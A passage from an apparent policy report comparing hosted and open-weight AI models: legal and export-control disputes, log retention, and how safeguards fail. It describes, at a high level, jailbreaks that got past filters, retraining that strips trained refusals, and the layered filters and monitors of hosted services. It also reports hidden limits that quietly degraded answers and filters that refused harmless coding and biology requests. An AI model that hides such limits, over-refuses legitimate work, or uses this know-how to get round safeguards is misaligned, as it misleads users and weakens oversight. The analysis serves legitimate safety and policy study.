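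The same announcement gives an unusually direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of the gap may be chance, and it would differ on other work, but a buyer who reads only the higher figure will overestimate the performance of the model it can buy.

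Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits that made its answers to some questions about building powerful AI models worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised visible fallbacks in a statement that Willison reproduces. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Hidden limits are worse for customers because a team that sees a refusal can use another model, while a team that unknowingly gets a worse answer may spend days looking for the fault in its own code.

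Open-weight models tend to obstruct users less than proprietary ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. This is as convenient for criminals as it is for legitimate security teams.

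### Languages and specialties

A model can also accept a request and handle it badly. On the translated exam questions described earlier, even OpenAI's o3 did much worse in Yoruba than in Spanish, so a Yoruba-speaking clinic would probably get worse answers than a Spanish-speaking one for the same price. The clinic cannot retrain a hosted model unless the provider sells fine-tuning, and fewer providers now do.

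A model's performance on specialist tasks can change quickly from one version to the next. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. A laboratory that rejected Fable 5 for its performance would have had reason to test again within months. Much of the appeal of hosted models is that buyers get improvements like this without doing anything.

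### Terms that exclude the customer's purpose

The best-documented clash over permitted use is between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

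Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also wanted Claude to keep running for up to six months, which illustrates that a customer can find a supplier unacceptable and still be unable to leave it quickly.

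Two courts have since disagreed, under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the contractor ban covered even work unrelated to the military, and calls the government's record "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

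On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Both sides were making claims about fitness for purpose. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in operations. Better performance could eventually resolve Anthropic's first concern but not the Pentagon's objection, because the supplier would have the same say over a more capable model under the same terms. An army that wants no outside veto needs either a provider that will accept its terms or weights it can run itself. That doesn't settle whether it should have either for these purposes,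 and critics of open release worry about this very loss of the provider's veto.

Most customers will never want an autonomous weapon, but the dispute still affected some of them because defence contractors that used Claude had to check whether they could keep using it. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Changes under the same name

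Providers retire models on their own schedules, which causes trouble for businesses as well as scientists trying to reproduce a result. Each time, a business has to test a successor, rewrite prompts that relied on the old model's behavior and, in regulated work, document all of it again.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June with one set of filters, returned from a suspension on 1 July with stricter security filters, and got looser biology filters on 7 August. The weights may have been identical throughout, but someone who sent it the same hundred security and biology questions in each period could have got three different sets of answers, some of them from a different model. Anthropic said in June that flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August they went to Opus 5.

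API changes can also break customers' software. To make it harder for competitors to train on Claude's outputs, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. It will extend the rule to everyone using future models, and expects this to affect a small number of customers' integrations.

Many changes to proprietary models are repairs. OpenAI's customers benefited when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for all of them at once. But a customer running a validated process wants notice of a change and the option to delay it. Open weights give the customer that option, but leave it to find and install the repairs itself. Although AISI is generally wary of releasing dangerous capabilities, it lists a dependable base that providers cannot change or deprecate among the real benefits of open weights.

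### Who can keep and read the logs

A court can override a provider's promise to delete a customer's requests. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything. Four months later she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

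As Willison explained, the order required OpenAI to keep supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which it had previously kept for 30 days. The order exempted Enterprise and Edu customers and those with a zero-retention agreement. A provider cannot be made to preserve data it never stored, but a small clinic on an ordinary plan had no such protection, even though it had no part in the lawsuit.

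OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever those accounts were.

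The publishers then won access to some of the material. On 5 January 2026 a judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Removing names protects patients less in medical text than it protects people in most other kinds of text, because an unusual illness and a date can be enough to identify a patient.

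Providers also keep logs for their own reasons. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5 because some attacks are spread over many requests and show up only when someone looks at the requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting that the policy would be unpopular and might lose it business. In August, OpenAI instead offered eligible API customers zero retention. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026) quotes an exception under which OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. A paediatric or forensic department that photographs injuries should ask what such a filter would do with its pictures.

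Anthropic then changed its policy with Fable 5.1, announcing a system that stores the logs in cloud space the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Eligible customers can use the model with zero retention until the system is ready. Hospitals that ruled out Fable 5 in June because of the 30-day rule may therefore be able to use its successors.

Courts can still order a hospital that runs a model locally to preserve or produce its logs. But the hospital would know about the order and could contest it, and its patients' data would not be subject to orders in a copyright case between other parties.

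### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

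Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received a friendly reply just before 9:58 pm and, a minute later, an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8. His connection failed 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's letter, on a Friday evening.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the evidence had come only by word of mouth. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal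 process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, since no provider can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the results are consistent with the government's decision to lift the controls once Anthropic had trained a filter against that one technique.

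Outsiders differed over who was to blame. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, who could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Neither explanation would have helped a customer predict the date the models were disabled.

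On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than eighteen days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

The restored model has a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, sends the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints of censored answers to basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Subscribers could use the model within their plans only until mid-July, after which they had to buy credits.

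*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the shutdown the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model. It warns that a company may depend on such a model without realising it, because a sales platform or coding tool calls the model in the background or a setting always picks the newest version. Replacing the model can also take time, because internal policies, promises to clients and industry rules may require the company to validate the substitute first.

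Most customers had had one tier of performance for only three days when they lost it, and they were without it for less than three weeks. Few can have rebuilt anything important around Fable 5 by then, so the damage was probably modest. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm. A copy of an open-weight model already on a hospital's server would have kept working that night, although a government can make using it illegal.

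### What providers offer, and where open weights fit badly

Providers offer solutions to several of these problems. Large customers can reach proprietary models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of the developer's own service, often choosing the region where their data stays. This helps with data handling but did not prevent the loss of availability in June, when cloud customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else and got it back later.

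Trusted-access programmes allow legitimate work that the filters would otherwise block. The provider vets an organisation and then relaxes specific safeguards for it. Anthropic runs one programme for security and one for the life sciences, where approved researchers can use Mythos 5.1. A drug company that is admitted has largely solved its problem with refusals. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, however, it was available only to a set of American organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A university in Nairobi or a two-person security firm may wait a long time for access.

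Fixed versions help with stability because the provider keeps each one running under its own name until an announced date, so customers can switch when they are ready. The system around a fixed version can still change, as Fable 5's filters show, and customers who care about this should have the contract cover both the version and the system.

Open-weight models can also be a poor fit. The best are less capable than the best proprietary models, and those a typical organisation can run are weaker still. Some reflect their developers' politics. DeepSeek's R1 avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or answers with the Chinese government's line. That would matter to a newsroom or a history teacher but hardly at all to a hospital. Documentation is often sparse too, and without details of the training data, an organisation cannot easily find out whether a model was trained on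 much Yoruba or many radiology reports.

Open-weight models are cheaper when someone else hosts them. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures are estimates from advertised prices and cover only hacking tasks. Costs are quite different for an organisation that buys its own machines.

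### A hospital's choice

Suppose a European hospital wants to summarise patients' notes before ward rounds, about 1,000 times a day. It could use Fable 5.1 through a cloud provider, with a European data centre and zero data retention, if it can get both. Or it could run gpt-oss-120b on a server with one 80 GB GPU, maintained by a small IT team.

Cost is the easiest to calculate. If a summary takes 5,000 tokens of notes and produces 1,000 tokens of text, it costs 10 cents at Fable 5.1's prices of 10 dollars per million tokens in and 50 dollars per million out. At 1,000 summaries a day, that comes to 100 dollars a day, or 36,500 dollars a year, plus the cost of any tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers. The hospital would pay more than that to hire an engineer, even before buying a server.

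The scores below run from 0 to 3, and a 0 rules an option out whatever its total. They are judgements, and another hospital would give different ones.

| Criterion | Fable 5.1, hosted | gpt-oss-120b, local | Facts that would change the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3: newer and much stronger in general | 2: did well on health conversations in 2025 | Doctors grade both blind and find no difference |
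| Permitted use | 2: clinical work allowed, but some notes may trigger a fallback | 3: permissive licence | The main user is a poisons unit or an infectious disease ward |
| Data handling | 2: depends on the contract | 3: records stay on site | A rule forbids sending records out (hosted falls to 0), or the hospital's network fails a security audit (local falls to 0) |
| Stability | 1: filters and versions can change | 3: changes only when the hospital decides | The provider agrees to fix the version and its filters for two years |
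| Availability | 2: professionally run, but others can cut it off | 2: nobody can cut it off, but one server can fail | The hospital buys a second server, or has already tested a substitute for the hosted model |
| Cost | 3: about 36,500 dollars a year | 1: server and staff | Volume rises tenfold, or the hospital already runs such servers |
| Total | 13 | 14 | |

The total does not settle the choice, because a one-point difference between guesses means nothing, but either of two facts in the last column would. If the hospital's regulator or lawyers forbid sending identifiable records to an outside company, it has to run the model locally. If it has nobody to patch the server and read the logs, it should not run the model locally, because a neglected machine full of patient records is a worse privacy risk than sending the records to an outside company under a good contract.

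If neither applies, the choice should depend on the doctors' blind test, especially on omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy looks just as tidy as one that includes it. If the hosted model misses something important in 1% of summaries and the local one in 3%, the local model produces 20 more bad summaries for every 1,000 a day, and no advantage in stability makes up for that. If the two rates are about the same, the local model's stability and privacy are probably worth paying for, especially if several hospitals share the server and the staff.

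The hospital could also rent gpt-oss-120b from a European host. Its records would leave the site, but it would not need its own server, and if the host closed, the hospital could run the same weights elsewhere. A hospital that picks Fable 5.1 can still keep gpt-oss-120b as a backup by validating it once, storing the file and familiarizing doctors with its summaries before the hosted service stops.

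## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Nobody can take back a copy of gpt-oss-120b once it has been downloaded, so a hospital can keep one on a server as a backup, and a fraudster can keep one too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds a copy can change how the model behaves, including by removing those refusals.

### Which safeguards stop working

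*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards into four kinds, according to how much control the developer needs over the environment where the model runs. Access rules, such as identity checks and bans, need the most control. Filters and monitors inspect requests and answers while the model is in use. The other two kinds, trained refusals and a lack of dangerous knowledge, are part of the model itself. A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge by keeping documents about biological weapons, for example, out of the training data.

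Access rules and the developer's own filters stop working when the weights are released, because both depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. If the developer publishes a filter alongside the weights, a school running the model may use it to prevent misuse by pupils, but the filter can't prevent misuse by an operator who leaves it out.

Refusals last longer, because they are in the weights. They go on working for anyone who uses the model as released. But a model learns its chemistry, biology and programming from trillions of words of text, and learns to refuse afterwards, from far less. The later training changes how the model responds to a dangerous request and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who can adjust the weights can reverse that change at a small fraction of what the model cost to build. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning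 on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. (Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect by accident, as the hospital might discover.)

Of the four safeguards, only missing knowledge has much chance of withstanding a determined user. Developers are still working out how to achieve it.

Jailbreaks work on hosted models too, but the provider can respond for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay as vulnerable as before, and an attacker working on a private machine can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing.

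Some open-weight models have little to lose. A joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking even before Moonshot published the weights, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*

### Why one skilled person is enough

Most people who would like to misuse a model could not retrain one, but they don't need to, because somebody else can do it once and publish the result. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modification can give many users a model with compromised safeguards. When a developer assesses whether its model's refusals could be stripped out, the skill of the most capable person willing to share the result therefore matters more than that of a typical criminal.

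Zhang proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. This is meant to make developers state whom they are worried about before they test a model. The list also helps show what changes when someone republishes an altered model. The person who alters it needs technical sophistication and some money for computing, while the people who download it need much less of both, or neither.

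A republished copy supplies only the model, so how much it matters depends on how much of the crime is left to do after the model has answered. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials, practical experience and months of undisturbed work. Producing abusive images of children requires only a computer, because the model's output is itself the illegal material. Hacking falls between the two, because the model can carry out part of the attack but the hacker still needs a target with a weakness and some way to profit from it.

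Size also limits who can misuse an altered model. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A teenager with a laptop could not run an altered Kimi K3. A criminal group could rent machines to run it and sell access, but the hosting company, the bills or the customers could lead investigators to the group. Running an altered model that fits on one graphics card leaves none of these traces.

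### How the gap grows with size

Until mid-2025, developers of open-weight models rarely published tests of what their models could do without refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reviewed the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of them had tested its models with the safeguards removed. Their software toolkit runs such tests, and they tried it on two model families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

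They measured each model's compliance and knowledge before and after removing its refusals. Compliance was the share of dangerous questions that the model answered instead of refusing. A language model wrote the questions (283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks), and an automated grader decided whether each reply complied. They measured knowledge by accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. These are mostly harmless in themselves, but they cover what someone building a weapon would need to know. Models seldom refuse them, so accuracy measures knowledge separately from refusal.

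Multiplying the two gives an estimate of what the researchers call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

The safety gap is how much this figure rises when a model's safeguards are removed. As released, Llama 3.1 8B answered almost none of the biological weapons questions, so its figure was 0. After the researchers removed its refusals, it answered 73% of them and got 73% of the multiple-choice biology questions right. Its figure rose to 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, so its safety gap was also 0.53.

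The table gives the biology results for the only removal technique that the team managed to apply to every Llama model. The figures in the last two columns are products of the published rates.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
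| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 66% | 67% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 82% | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Someone who tested only the released versions would conclude that the 405-billion-weight model was about as safe as the 1-billion-weight model. With the refusals removed, it scores twice as high. Accuracy hardly changes in any row, which supports the view that refusal training hid the models' knowledge without removing it.

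The gap is slightly smaller for the 70-billion-weight model than for the 8-billion one, because the larger model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions as released. The Qwen results show the same effect more strongly. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 75% of the biological weapons questions as released and 79% after its safeguards were removed, a gap of only four percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B went from 21% to 92%. A small gap can therefore mean that a model had almost no safeguards to remove. The compliance rate after removal is more useful than the gap for judging a release.

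Tampering sometimes damaged the models. One technique lowered the quality of their answers to ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another left quality almost unchanged, so an attacker does not necessarily have to accept a worse model to get a compliant one.

The measure is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous questions were correct, partly because publishing a set of correct answers would itself be dangerous. If models do worse on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones, the estimates are too high. Each multiple-choice question also has four options, so a model that answered every question by guessing would still score about 0.25. This makes the smallest Llama's 0.33 less alarming and the difference between small and large models more striking. But results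 from two model families with ordinary refusal training, neither trained to resist tampering, cannot show that the pattern holds for all models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The toolkit measures the knowledge already in a model, but a determined attacker might also add new knowledge through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

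OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that attacker, using the company's best training methods on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They trained another to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and a third to break into computer systems, using 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

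The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading proprietary models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks. It also compared the biology results with those of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models of the time. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, helped run four further tests.

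| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
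| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests | Pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expertise | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Competition problems at professional level | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Chaining several steps into a complete attack | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

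Testing only the released model can be very misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but after the biology training it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had made extra training data for that skill. A novice in a laboratory would probably need help working out why a procedure went wrong, which is a different ability from knowing a great deal about the procedure.

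The hacking results barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. The fine-tuned model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded group searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network would find it much harder.

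According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking, and OpenAI released the weights.

OpenAI reached this conclusion by assuming that someone would remove gpt-oss's refusals and asking whether the model was weak enough to release anyway. This seems the right question for any open release, and a much more demanding one than how often the released model refuses. But the argument relies on the model being weak, so it fails once a model is strong enough to cross the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might do so if progress continued at a similar pace. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had already begun to treat its proprietary ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry.

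The study may have understated gpt-oss's risks in some ways and overstated them in others. OpenAI was judging its own product. It used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, while a real attacker might combine several models or use specialised software. The comparison with o3 may also make gpt-oss look safer than it was, because the public could only use o3 with its refusals on and with OpenAI watching, while anyone can use gpt-oss without either. But OpenAI probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the three rival open models because it did not give them the same malicious training, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods.

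An attacker with a smaller budget might still get much of the improvement in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of it to removing refusals, which people have been doing to open models for years, and to the browser. On this evidence, the expensive, specialised part of the attack added less than the more widely available parts.

The results also apply only to gpt-oss-120b. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a finding that OpenAI's model was too weak to be very dangerous in August 2025 does not apply to them, and each needs its own test. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

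### Abuse on record

Evidence of what people have actually done with public weights, rather than what they could do, is uneven and strongest for images.

Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say the same in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. The two publications share several authors, so they are hardly independent confirmation, but the claim fits what is known about the technology. Image generators can be small enough for a home computer, and people can fine-tune them on a modest number of pictures, whereas a hosted service would try to block such requests and could report the customer.

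The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it taken down. It found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The headline increase of 40% understates the change because it compares half a year with a full one. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 images to 1,052.

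These numbers cover only still images. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the volume of video is growing noticeably. It also describes a service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. The service had received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

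The IWF counted images that its analysts found and judged illegal. People certainly made more images than that, and part of the increase could come from better searching. The published totals also do not break the images down by model. It is reasonable to infer from earlier research on the tools offenders use that open-weight models made most of them, but the figures do not show that open-weight models account for the whole increase since 2025.

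Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have identified some built for malicious tasks. Many of these models are on public sites for anyone to download. The number of altered models does not show how many are used for crime, because people also want models without refusals for writing violent fiction, for testing the security of their own systems, or because the original refused too many innocent questions. The AI search company Perplexity removed a trained refusal when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Wallace and colleagues cite the resulting model, R1 1776, as one of their examples. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people use altered models to do harm.

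The most recent evidence on hacking is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued on 24 November 2026. Organisations in several sectors had told the agency about attacks using software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The programs were originally meant for security teams testing their own defences. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the programs' wide availability, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the programs, Artex, which was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

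The quotation gives open-weight models and illegal resellers as alternatives. Illegal resellers sell access to models that somebody else hosts, which presumably include proprietary ones. The agency did not say how many attacks there were or how many used each source, so its warning is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models but weak evidence of how much they depend on them. Without open-weight models, some of these attackers would presumably buy stolen access instead, at a higher price and with some risk of losing it.

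The agency also said that attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper, but that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and had gained no ability that was previously out of reach. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily, though future tools may be stealthier. Even so, a year earlier OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss could not get through a simple simulated network without hints. The two are not directly comparable, since criminals can pick easy targets and use better software around the model, but it would be unwise to rely on the 2025 result now.

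None of these publications documents an attack in which someone used an altered open-weight model to make a biological weapon. Concern about such attacks rests on tests like OpenAI's and on how bad a single success could be.

### Why private misuse is hard to see

A company that hosts a model can publish what it learns from its logs about misuse, as OpenAI has done in several reports. These reports make misuse of hosted models more visible than misuse of open-weight models, so a comparison based on published cases will overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

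When someone runs a downloaded model privately, the developer has no such logs, and labels in the output cannot replace them. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosted service can add a hidden mark to the text or images it generates, but someone running the model privately can leave the mark out or remove it. An investigator who has a fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it.

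Private misuse therefore comes to light mostly through its consequences. Abuse images circulate, and analysts find some of them. Intruders leave traces on their victims' networks. Police may seize a computer with an altered model on it. The misuse that people fear most is among the least likely to be detected in time to stop it, because someone who spends months asking a private model about pathogens leaves no such evidence until they buy something suspicious, talk to someone who reports them, or succeed.

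People who favour open release cannot treat the small number of documented cases as proof that little abuse takes place, because most of it would go unrecorded, but their opponents cannot assume a large hidden total either. The available counts cover images, uploads and reported attacks, which are only indirect measures of how many people take advantage of missing safeguards. Hugging Face can count the downloads of an altered model, but it cannot tell whether a user is a novelist or a fraudster, or see what they type.

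## How well proprietary models resist misuse

The claim that proprietary models are robust against abuse rests on the fact that providers can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker version of this claim. Experts need hours or days to break the best-protected hosted models, but other hosted models take little effort to break, and providers have caught some serious abuse only after it had done damage.

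### A request's path through the layers

Providers of hosted models first try to prevent misuse by checking accounts. They may ask for a phone number or a payment card and turn away customers from some countries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. These checks stop banned users who return under the same name, but they do little to stop someone with a clean record or a stolen identity from asking a model how to make a poisonous gas.

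Next, an input filter scores the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. It catches direct questions about weapons but does much worse on questions that a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would ask in the same words.

If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to score badly. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as high-risk.

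An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. It catches dangerous answers to questions that looked innocent. Some answers only make sense alongside the question, so Anthropic now uses a filter that judges the two together.

Providers can monitor many conversations for patterns, such as one account probing dozens of companies' networks. Monitoring requires logs and takes time, so it tends to find abuse after the model has given some help. The provider can then ban the account, though its owner may open another. The provider can also train its filters against the method that worked. This stops that method and perhaps similar ones, but a new method may still work.

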